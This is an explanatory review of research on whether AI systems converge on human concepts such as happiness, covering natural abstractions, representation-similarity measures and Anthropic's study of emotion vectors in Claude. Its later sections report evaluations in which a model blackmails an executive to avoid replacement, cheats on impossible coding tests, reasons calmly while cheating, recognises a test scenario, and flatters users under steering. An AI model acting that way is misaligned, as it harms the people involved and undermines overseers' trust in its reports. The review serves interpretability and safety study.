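Some critics worry that a concept built from information available at a distance would cover only outward appearance, so a machine would count a good imitation of a person as a person. Wentworth answers that hidden features can be redundant too. All the trees of one species have roughly the same DNA sequence, and biologists had a concept of that sequence before they could read it. This answer also works for humans, because they share most of their DNA. It is less convincing for happiness, because nobody has identified an inner feature that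 all happy people share.

### Wentworth's own estimates

Wentworth once gave about a 70% chance that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He later raised this to at least 85%. He is less certain that human values are natural abstractions in their own right, mainly because values can differ so much between distant cultures. (He also disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, about how alien an AI system's ontology is likely to be.)

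Happiness belongs partly in each group. The state of mind is one of the things that people care about, but calling a whole life happy is a value judgement, so the 85% doesn't apply to that sense of the word. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth suggests that when people keep getting confused over a word because no two of them have quite the same concept, that is a sign the word has no natural abstraction behind it. Nurses rarely get confused in this way when they call a resident cheerful this morning, but people often do when they argue about whether she has had a happy life.

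### Agreeing on what there is to predict

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, but people may build a machine because it predicts better than they do. If the robot can tell from a resident's gait that she will refuse lunch, and the nurse can't, they don't agree on the observables. The agents only need to agree on the chosen X₁ and X₂, though, so an inspector could pick observables on which people and the machine make nearly the same predictions. But the paper states agreement as an exact equality, and the theorem's error terms cover only mediation and redundancy.

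The agents also have to divide the world into the same observables, and Jenner and colleagues show that whether a shared concept exists can depend on this division. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If the observables are their two positions, each position reveals which side they are on, so the side is a redundancy. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance gives no information about the side, so the side is not a redundancy in this description.

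Wentworth replied that physics makes some divisions more natural than others, because things mostly affect what is close to them and no ordinary sensor mixes the states of several distant places. One critic answered that a centre of mass and a set of distances from it is a reasonable way to describe many particles. Wentworth's reply seems good enough for a person in a room, since a face and a pulse are separate things to any sensor. The natural divisions are harder to identify for a language model, which may read about a smile and a racing heart in the same sentence.

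### Several concepts at once

Some sets of observables have no natural latent. An exact one requires a fact that can be determined with certainty from each observable alone and that explains all the dependence between them. A resident's face, words, choices and pulse probably have no such fact in common.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) is more flexible because it allows for many latents that each explain part of the data. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, introduces it with the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, which correspond to latent variables, and each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to keep the pile small. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations,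 so putting those in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects avoids writing them out twice.

Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same data nearly as well as possible end up with nearly equivalent latents. *A summary of Condensation* explains that the equivalence holds for each latent taken together with the more general ones above it. It also shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case in which a single notebook has all the tags.

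For the resident, one notebook might cover manners, with tags for her face and words. Another might cover pain, with tags for her face and pulse, and a third might cover mood, with all four tags. This is closer to how people think about her, and it suggests how a machine could come to represent mood separately from manners, since her pulse is a sign of her mood but not of her manners.

Faked smiles are still a problem, because in a perfect condensation each latent must be recoverable from any one of the observables it contributes to. The summary's example of data that nearly meets this condition is tightly clustered points, where one point is almost enough to locate the centre of its cluster. A single smile is much weaker evidence of mood. When the condition holds only roughly, information from one latent can leak into its neighbours, and a translation may need several of them. An inspector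 might then find the machine's version of a resident's mood spread across its latents for mood, manners and pain.

### Whether anyone could read the translation

Even a perfect translation might be useless in practice. Jenner and colleagues point out that the theory is about information and ignores how a system encodes it. An encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't extract it. Similarly, a machine's latent could fully determine whether a person is happy even if no linear probe or other practical decoder could extract the answer. Wentworth accepted this criticism, and had already noted in the interview that an agent could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and still behave optimally. He expects training to favour strategies that still work when the data changes slightly, and he thinks those strategies will tend to use natural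 abstractions.

That expectation is unproven. In 2023 Jenner and colleagues found no proof that training produces natural abstractions, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so it is useful to a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest possible redund, so it helps a system that can't rely on any one input. For example, a robot whose camera fails in the dark does better if it tracks whatever the resident's face and voice both reveal.

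### Concepts for different purposes

The objection most relevant to the care-home robot is that concepts depend on what they are for. Some biblical texts count whales as fish, while biologists count them as mammals. Wentworth replies that both groupings are natural and that they overlap. Comparing whales with fish is more useful for studying their body shape, and comparing them with mammals is more useful for studying their metabolism. On this view, the world supplies the possible categories, and an agent's purposes determine which ones it uses. Agents also have many purposes in common, because almost any goal requires an agent to keep working and to predict the things around it.

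This is a good defence of the hypothesis, but an inspector might want more. If minds learn only subsets of a shared set of concepts, the robot may have learned "no trouble", which includes both contented and sedated residents, without ever learning "content". The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if the robot's latent accounts for all the dependence between the observables, and a reward for finishing its rounds gives the robot no incentive to model all of it.

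Condensation includes purposes explicitly. Demski suggests treating the variables that the latents must explain as questions of interest, and two agents can expect to share concepts if they are trying to answer the same questions. For example, a nurse and a robot that only has to predict who will take her tablets are trying to answer different questions.

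## Do trained networks converge on the same concepts, and are they human ones?

The natural latent theorem gives conditions under which two minds must share a concept, but it doesn't show that training produces minds that meet those conditions. Researchers can look for shared concepts in existing networks by feeding the same items to two networks and comparing which items have similar activations in each. They don't match the activations number by number, because the fifth number in one network's list has nothing to do with the fifth in the other's.

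### Two measures of similarity

Suppose two networks each place six words on a line. (Real networks use thousands of dimensions.) Network A puts "cheerful" at 0, "happy" at 1, "content" at 3, "sedated" at 6, "sad" at 10 and "tearful" at 11. Network B puts them, in the same order, at 0, 4, 6, 7, 12 and 13.

*Neighbour overlap* finds each word's k nearest words in both networks and averages the share that the two lists have in common. With k = 2:

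| Word | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheerful | happy, content | happy, content | 2 of 2 |
| happy | cheerful, content | content, sedated | 1 of 2 |
| content | happy, cheerful | sedated, happy | 1 of 2 |
| sedated | content, sad | content, happy | 1 of 2 |
| sad | tearful, sedated | tearful, sedated | 2 of 2 |
| tearful | sad, sedated | sad, sedated | 2 of 2 |

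The average score is 0.75, whereas two unrelated networks would average k/(n − 1) for n items, which is 0.4 here. The average doesn't show that B places "sedated" closer to "happy" than "cheerful" is, which would worry anyone running a care home.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the whole pattern at once. For each network, subtract the average activation from every item's activation, then make a table K of the products between every pair of items. The score is

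CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds the results. The bottom line scales the total so that identical patterns score 1. The six words score 0.94 because the wide gap between the happy and sad words dominates both tables, and moving "happy" towards "sedated" barely changes them.

Neither measure changes if one network's whole picture is rotated, flipped or enlarged. The robot that tracks contentment and alertness would therefore match perfectly with the robot that tracks their sum and difference, because switching between the two only rotates or flips the picture and enlarges it by a factor of √2. So even a perfect score wouldn't show that both robots have a single number for contentment.

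### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable, even if they train on different data, and even if some learn from images and others from text. They gave 1,024 photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They then compared which items each model represented as most similar to each other, and found that more capable language models overlapped more with the vision models.

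López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) summarise two of Huh and colleagues' explanations for why networks converge in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. Each extra task a network is trained on rules out some ways of representing the data, so a network trained on many tasks has fewer options left. Large networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further. If this also holds for moods, a network that has learned about happy people only from text and one that has learned about them only from images should end up with similar concepts of happiness.

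Four papers from 2026 dispute what the measurements show. In February, Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can score higher on similarity by chance. One reason is width, because the chance level of CKA is roughly the networks' effective dimension (the number of directions in which their activations vary substantially) divided by the number of items. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.05 if they had 50 effective dimensions each, and about 0.29 if they had 300. The chance level of neighbour overlap with k = 10 is 1% in both cases.

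The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer network and a 32-layer network have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items of one network, so that captions no longer matched their photographs, and repeated the comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This gave a threshold c that chance scores rarely exceed. They then replaced each real score s with (s − c)/(1 − c), or with zero if s was below c. After this calibration, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the rise in neighbour overlap remained. The networks matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker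 claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

### Which part of the agreement survives

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reported that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger sets of items unless k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, grows in proportion. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same with k fixed at 10. For pairs of vision and language models, the median overlap fell from 0.091 on 256 photographs to 0.0085 on 16,384.

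That last figure is still about 14 times the chance level, but it means the two networks share less than one neighbour in a hundred. Shi and colleagues explain that the larger set tests finer distinctions, because the ten nearest photographs out of 16,384 are much closer to the original than the ten nearest out of 256. Two networks might agree that a beach is unlike a kitchen without agreeing on which of a hundred beaches are most alike. Similarly, they might agree on the difference between laughing and crying but not on the difference between contentment and resignation.

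In September, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that the earlier comparison had mixed up two differences between its measures. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, they used a global measure that ignores exact distances. They built each network's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This overlap survived calibration and generally rose with model size. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement weakened and the rise flattened out, both locally and globally. They concluded that networks converge on which items are related, at both scales, but much less on how far apart those items are.

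Matching trees can prove little. In the six-word example, both networks have the words in the same order, so their trees are identical and score 1, even though "happy" has a different nearest neighbour in each. Shi and colleagues note that a spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. On the real networks, these links made up about 88% of the links that the trees shared, so a measure meant to compare global structure mostly repeats a local one.

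Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the February calibration. The chance level of CKA varies by layer, and the layer with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if the best match comes from other layers. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model's is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.14.

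This happened in some real families of language models. Shi and colleagues measured each trend as a rank correlation between model size and similarity, where 1 means similarity always rises with size and −1 means it always falls. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the trend only changed from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested.

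They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right, since two of the four families had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. In one family, BLOOMZ, a different standard way of scaling the activations also reversed the trends of both CKA and neighbour overlap at middle layers. So even the local trend, which survived calibration, can depend on how the activations are scaled.

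Shi and colleagues proved that, in a small idealised model, two networks trained on different objectives can differ only because one stretches distances that the other compresses. Whichever of two pairs is closer in one network is then also closer in the other. But in real pairs of vision and language models, allowing for uneven stretching explained almost none of the remaining disagreement, which means that these networks differ in which things they represent as similar.

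### Untrained networks agree too

A similarity score can be far above chance without reflecting anything the networks have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared how 14 language models represented 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, then repeated the comparison with untrained versions of the models, whose weights were still random. The untrained networks scored as more alike than the trained ones, both on average CKA (0.864 against 0.612) and on neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435).

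Shuffling the items wouldn't expose this, because the chance level of neighbour overlap here is below 1%. Shuffling tests whether two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways. Untrained networks with random weights do, probably because similar texts remain similar after passing through similarly built networks, but they haven't learned what "happy" means. To find out whether training gives networks shared concepts, researchers need to compare trained networks with untrained ones as well as with shuffled items.

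Usama and Chang conclude that training drives networks apart, but their other results suggest that it does so mainly in the later layers, which are closest to the model's answer. They split each trained network at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point, about the same as for untrained networks, and only 0.274 after it. An inspector who finds a concept in one network's early layers may therefore be able to find it in another's, but should be less confident about how the second network uses it.

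The networks were also more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830), although maths showed the opposite pattern. Agreement between networks is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

### Agreement and meaning

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if better measurements settled the dispute in favour of convergence, that wouldn't show what the shared states are about. They borrow a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a state that dogs usually cause may also occur when someone sees a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", so it can never be wrong. The state also correlates with certain patterns of light on the retina, and correlation doesn't explain why it should be about the dog instead.

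Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't show whether the networks represent happiness or smiling, because both could respond to a polite smile just as they do to real contentment.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does for the system. According to one group of theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. In older versions, that function comes from evolution, which would exclude neural networks. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows it to come from learning too, so a state can come to represent something because responding to that thing has repeatedly led to success. On this view, a robot rewarded for quick rounds and a nurse who tries to comfort people could group residents in the same way, even though the robot's state represents who takes their tablets and the nurse's represents who is well.

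This is a good objection to the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality. Landau and Keren acknowledge that the hypothesis also has a more modest version, that networks converge on similar statistical models of their data. Their objection mostly does not apply to that version.

### Comparing networks with people

Even if networks agree with each other, their concepts might not match ours. One way to compare the two is to show people and models three things and ask which is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) reports human answers for photographs of 1,854 objects. Whether two objects go together depends on the third. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

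Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put 4.7 million such questions to each of two models. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Google's Gemini Pro Vision pictures of them. Du and colleagues then scored each object on 66 dimensions, chosen so that the scores predicted the answers. People and models shared many dimensions, such as those for animals, food and vehicles. Some dimensions for colour and shape appeared only in people's answers, while the models had narrower categories such as headwear and frozen treats. When Du and colleagues used the scores to sort objects into 18 categories, they got 87% right with the human scores, 83% with GPT-3.5's and 78% with Gemini's.

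Both models are now old, but a further test by Du and colleagues matters more for inspection. They worked out the similarities between objects for a newer model, Qwen2-VL, separately from its answers and from its activations. The similarities from its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, but those from its activations only 0.42. A model can therefore give fairly human answers while the simplest reading of its activations looks much less human. The gap was small for Llama 3.1, a text-only model, with correlations of 0.51 from answers and 0.49 from activations. The structure researchers find can also depend on how they ask. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reported that people's concepts had much the same structure whether they listed features, chose between triplets or rated pairs, while the structure from language models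 of that time depended more on the task.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared over 40 language models with classic psychology data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture. They grouped each model's activations into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1. The models' best layers scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and did at least as well as models a hundred times its size. This is evidence against scale being the main thing that brings networks closer to human concepts.

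The models did much worse on *typicality*, which is how good an example of its category something is. For instance, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a bat. For most models, the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. If the same is true of moods, a model could reliably sort "happy" from "sad" without sharing our sense of which cases are clear and which are doubtful, and an inspector would most want agreement on the doubtful ones.

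Shani and colleagues suggest that this happens because models compress more than people do. They score a set of categories by adding the information needed to pick out an item's category to a penalty for how widely the items in each category are spread. With eight words, two groups of four need one bit and four groups of two need two bits, but the smaller groups usually have less spread. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. But this comparison favours the models, because it measures spread in the models' own activations, and the clustering method looks for groups with little spread there. Imel and Zaslavsky point out in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* that people compress colours very well, with names that come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Among the models they tested, only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of trade-offs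 found in human languages.

### How close these tests come to happiness

The odd-one-out studies tested only things that can be photographed, which excludes emotions. A few of the 1,854 objects are people or parts of people. *Centaur* (2024), which describes a model that predicts human choices in psychology experiments, prints some of the triplets, and they include "boy", "beard" and "toe". We can learn little from so few items about whether a model's concept of a human matches ours.

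*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared a language model's concepts with people's similarity ratings for a standard list of 999 word pairs, which includes "happy" and "cheerful". But a single correlation over the whole list doesn't show how well the model did on emotions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not on those that do. Happiness has both kinds of feature, so a model may learn from text that happiness is good and that people seek it, but still have a poor idea of how it feels in the body.

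Researchers have also compared language models with human brain scans. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, most of which used a model's activations to predict brain activity in people who were reading, listening or watching. Larger models tended to give better predictions, which the reviewers took as support for the Platonic hypothesis. But when one of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed. As with CKA, some of the apparent benefit may come from larger models having more numbers to fit.

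### What agreement would show

Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, often with captions that people wrote. If the models end up with similar concepts, the structure of the world might lead any learner to those concepts, or the models might have picked them up from us. The similarity supports the natural abstraction hypothesis only if the first explanation is right, and these experiments can't distinguish the two.

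The second explanation is still encouraging for someone inspecting a language model. Human writing is full of human distinctions, and learning them helps a model predict it, so a concept found in one model is worth looking for in the next. But models can also learn the same mistake. If care-home records often describe sedated residents as "settled and content", every model that learns from them may place "sedated" close to "content". Agreement among a hundred such models would add little to the evidence from one, because they would all have learned it from the same source.

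Agreement among such models also gives little reason to expect the same from a care-home robot that learns only from its sensors and its reward for finished rounds. Researchers could test this by training several robots without any human text or labels, giving them different tasks, and comparing how they group the same residents. The useful cases would be mornings when a sedated woman and a contented one both take their tablets right away. If the robots consistently grouped the contented woman with a cheerful one who refuses her tablets, they couldn't have copied that grouping from us.

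## How do language models represent happiness?

The studies that compared networks with one another or with people mostly left out emotions, but Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for representations of them. Sofroniew and colleagues had good reason to expect these, because a language model first learns to predict human writing, and what people write depends on how they feel. A frustrated customer, for example, writes a different email from a satisfied one. The delivery agent has the same reason to learn the guard's mood.

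### Building a vector for "happy"

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "calm" to "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who felt that way, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the feeling through what the character did, said and noticed.

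The researchers then ran the stories back through the model. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each token at each layer. For each story, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion should be clear by then. They turned these averages into an *emotion vector* in three steps:

1. Average the activations over all the stories for one emotion.
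2. Subtract the average across all the emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common.
3. Remove the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral conversations, taking enough of them to account for half of that variation.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the "happy" stories average (3, 4) and all the emotions together average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 3). If neutral conversations differ from one another mainly in the second number, perhaps because it reflects how formal the text is, step 3 sets that number to zero, leaving (2, 0). The researchers score a new text by how far its activation lies along this vector, much as a linear probe does with its weights. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

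Claude both wrote and read the stories, so the vector captures what Claude associates with the word "happy", rather than anyone's own report of being happy. The researchers checked a sample of the stories by hand, which makes it likely that people would describe the characters in the same way. But the method can't show whether Claude could tell a happy person from someone who only seems happy.

### Meaning or vocabulary?

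Across a large collection of documents, each emotion vector was most active on passages that matched its emotion. The "happy" vector also became more active when a user wrote that their daughter had just taken her first steps, although the message didn't name a feeling.

But texts about happy people share a vocabulary even when the word "happy" never appears. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much this vocabulary could explain. The test used *static word vectors*, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on which words tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in each story, ignoring their order. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories covering 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated from the same instructions with a different model.

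The word averages picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Given a story about one emotion and a story about another, they scored the first story higher for its emotion in 84% to 88% of cases. So a system needs no concept richer than a record of which words go together to recognise emotions in stories that never name them.

Word averages can't explain the results of tests in which only a number changed. In one test, a user says they took a certain dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "afraid" became more active and "calm" less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. In another version, the user says they feel really great and all their pain is gone. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, "terrified" became more active in the later layers, even though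 the cheerful words stayed the same.

This is good evidence that the model combines the dose with the rest of the message. It could have learned to do so from written warnings about overdoses, but it has to apply them to this case. The result is less useful for inferring the user's mood, because the user may well feel great. The vector seems to reflect the danger of the situation and the worried reply Claude is about to write.

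By the late layers, the vectors also reflected simple negation. In the early layers, a statement that someone was *not* feeling an emotion activated that emotion's vector about as strongly as a statement that they were. By the late layers, the activation for the negated statement had fallen almost to zero. This is encouraging because the truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann fitted to LLaMA often failed on negated sentences, though the sentences used to test the emotion vectors were easy.

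### Where happiness sits among the emotions

Psychologists often arrange emotions along two scales: *valence*, from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal*, from calm to intense. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the 171 vectors. The direction in which the vectors differed most accounted for 26% of their variation and correlated with people's ratings of valence at 0.81. The next direction accounted for 15% and correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. The researchers weren't surprised by this and expected that simple word vectors might produce something similar.

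The finer arrangement of the vectors is more useful to someone looking for happiness. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, "happy" was grouped with "ecstatic", "thrilled" and "jubilant"; "content" with "calm", "serene" and "safe"; and "satisfied" and "fulfilled" with "grateful" and "kind". The "happy" vector most encouraged the model to write words such as "excited" and "exciting". An inspector who used only this vector could miss quieter happiness, such as that of a care-home resident enjoying a peaceful afternoon.

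"Content" was also in a different cluster from "resigned" and "docile", which were grouped with "listless", "sleepy" and "worn out". This matters because a robot rewarded for quick rounds might put contented and sedated residents in the same category. Claude seems to have separate concepts for the two, at least when it has written a story about each. The study didn't test whether Claude would distinguish them when reading a nurse's note that a woman "settled well" after her medication.

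A high "happy" score may also reflect little more than general pleasantness. About two-thirds of the study's 171 emotion words fell into clusters named for fear, anger, despair, suspicion or exhaustion. The average of the 171 vectors therefore leans towards the unpleasant, and subtracting it adds some general pleasantness to the vectors for "happy" and every other pleasant emotion.

A concept can look much more or less specific depending on what researchers compare it with. Barenholtz describes an example from Tagliabue and colleagues, who looked for a "pain" direction in 25 open models. When they subtracted comparison sentences that included other unpleasant situations, the pain direction had a similarity of only 0.21 to the direction for negative emotion, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they subtracted neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose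 to 0.77.

### Whose happiness?

When Claude talks to a user, the "happy" vector could represent either one's happiness. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who had put all their retirement savings into a colleague's favourite cryptocurrency. They measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again just before Claude's reply. The two sets of readings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11). The later reading predicted the reply's tone better (0.87) than the earlier one did (0.59).

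The same vector can reflect the user's feelings while the model reads the user's words, then reflect the tone of Claude's answer. To separate the two, the researchers generated dialogues in which each speaker had an independently chosen emotion. They found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another for those of the other person. The two sets pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but the emotions were arranged in much the same way within each. The same pattern appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set was specific to Claude or the user.

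While Claude is answering, the ordinary "happy" vector mostly reflects the tone of the answer. A separate set of vectors represents the user's mood, so an inspector would need to use that set to check whether Claude represents the user as happy.

Steering gave some support to this interpretation of the second set. When the researchers pushed Claude towards "the other speaker is afraid", it offered reassurance, and when they pushed it towards "the other speaker is angry", it apologised. The vector for "the other speaker is happy" is odder, because the speaker's own emotions it most resembled were astonishment, disgust and horror. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that such resemblances may partly come from quirks in the dialogues, which Claude wrote. Even so, it would be a mistake to trust that vector as a measure of a user's happiness without more tests.

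These vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion helps to predict the next few words, and none of them tracks one person's emotions through a whole conversation. If Claude writes a story in the middle of a conversation, the vectors switch to the character's emotions. The model can still recover what it read earlier through *attention*, a mechanism that lets language models look back at previous tokens. For example, after a sentence saying that one person was anxious and another was calm, mentioning the calm person again reactivated the "calm" vector in the model's later layers.

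The researchers also looked for a lasting record of how a character feels. They trained a linear probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt, using dialogues in which the character showed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotion, so the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the dialogues. The model may keep a lasting record in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it may reconstruct the emotion from earlier tokens when needed.

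In this search, the researchers found what they call *emotion deflection* vectors, which are relevant to the resident who smiles because her parents taught her to. They used dialogues in which a character privately felt one emotion and displayed another. The vectors respond when the situation suggests an emotion that the speaker isn't showing, as when someone with every reason to be angry insists that it's okay. In one test, a character grieving for his grandmother said he felt lost without her. When the researchers steered the model towards deflected sadness, he instead said "I'm fine" and asked to be alone.

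The deflection vectors had little similarity to the ordinary vectors for the same emotions, so the model represents covering up sadness differently from expressing it. An inspector could use the deflection vectors to detect a polite smile. They would be less useful for the silent man enjoying his crossword, because the deflection vectors for pleasant emotions were hard to interpret. The researchers suggest this is because people hide pleasant emotions less often and less consistently.

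### Do the vectors affect what the model does?

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the vectors influence Claude's stated preferences. They listed 64 activities and had the model choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 possible ordered pairs. From these choices they calculated an Elo score, as used to rate chess players, for each activity. An activity's score rises when the model chooses it, and rises more when the model chooses it over a popular one. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

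The researchers then measured each emotion vector on the words describing an activity. The "blissful" readings had a correlation of 0.71 with the activities' scores, and the "hostile" readings had a correlation of −0.74. To test whether the vectors influenced the model's choices, they steered the model while it read half of the activities but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, an activity that gained 212 points would be chosen about 77% of the time over one that previously had the same score. Across 35 emotions, vectors that better predicted the original preferences also shifted them more when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85.

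The vectors clearly affect the choices, but it's less clear how. The steering was strong, at 0.5 times the typical size of an activation, and it changed how the model understood the activities. At a strength of 0.3, "blissful" led Claude to describe defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its description no longer reflected the fraud. Some activities may therefore have gained points because the model misread them. The experiment is also better evidence about pleasantness than about happiness in particular, because the vectors for more pleasant emotions tended to match the preferences more closely.

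Much weaker steering, at a twentieth of the typical activation size, was enough to change the model's behaviour in two tests of misconduct. In the first, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The test measures whether the model blackmails him. The second test asks the model to write a program that adds up a list of numbers impossibly fast. No legitimate solution can pass, but the model can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test data. The table shows how often the model blackmailed or cheated.

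| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

On a wider set of seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the finished version identified the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

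Pleasantness explained the preference results, but these effects depended on the specific emotion. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering towards "angry" increased it at lower strengths, but at higher strengths the model told the whole company about the affair and so could no longer use it as a threat. These differences support the claim that the vectors represent separate concepts. The text didn't always reveal the emotion. When steered towards "desperate", the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

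In a third set of tests, the researchers measured *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. For example, one user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally explained politely why this was probably coincidence and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift. That answer might please the user more in the short term, but Claude's normal answer is probably better for them.

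Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", without claiming that the model feels them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* questions even the word "functional", because human emotions reorganise a person's attention, speed of decision and motivation, and it's unclear whether Claude's vectors do more than adjust its output. The paper adds that the same human emotion can look different in the brain from one occasion to the next, whereas Claude's patterns are consistent. This consistency is a reasonable objection to calling the patterns emotions, but not to calling them concepts of emotions, since a doctor's concept of a migraine can stay the same however much migraines vary.

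### Other models

Sofroniew and colleagues think the vectors come mostly from the model's first stage of training, on human writing, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. Readings from before and after assistant training correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. If the researchers are right, other models trained on human writing should have similar concepts.

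Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, had already found some evidence of this in three families of smaller open models. They took neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions, and found the directions in which the activations varied most. They then checked these directions against writing by people, including English tweets, Hindi short stories, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and French texts for children.

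The average direction for each emotion was similar in the artificial sentences and the human writing, with scores from 0.83 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is identical. Scores for other languages were about as high as for English. But linear classifiers using these directions identified the emotion of an individual text only 39% to 47% of the time. Single readings are therefore unreliable, which matters to a nurse who wants to know about one resident on one morning.

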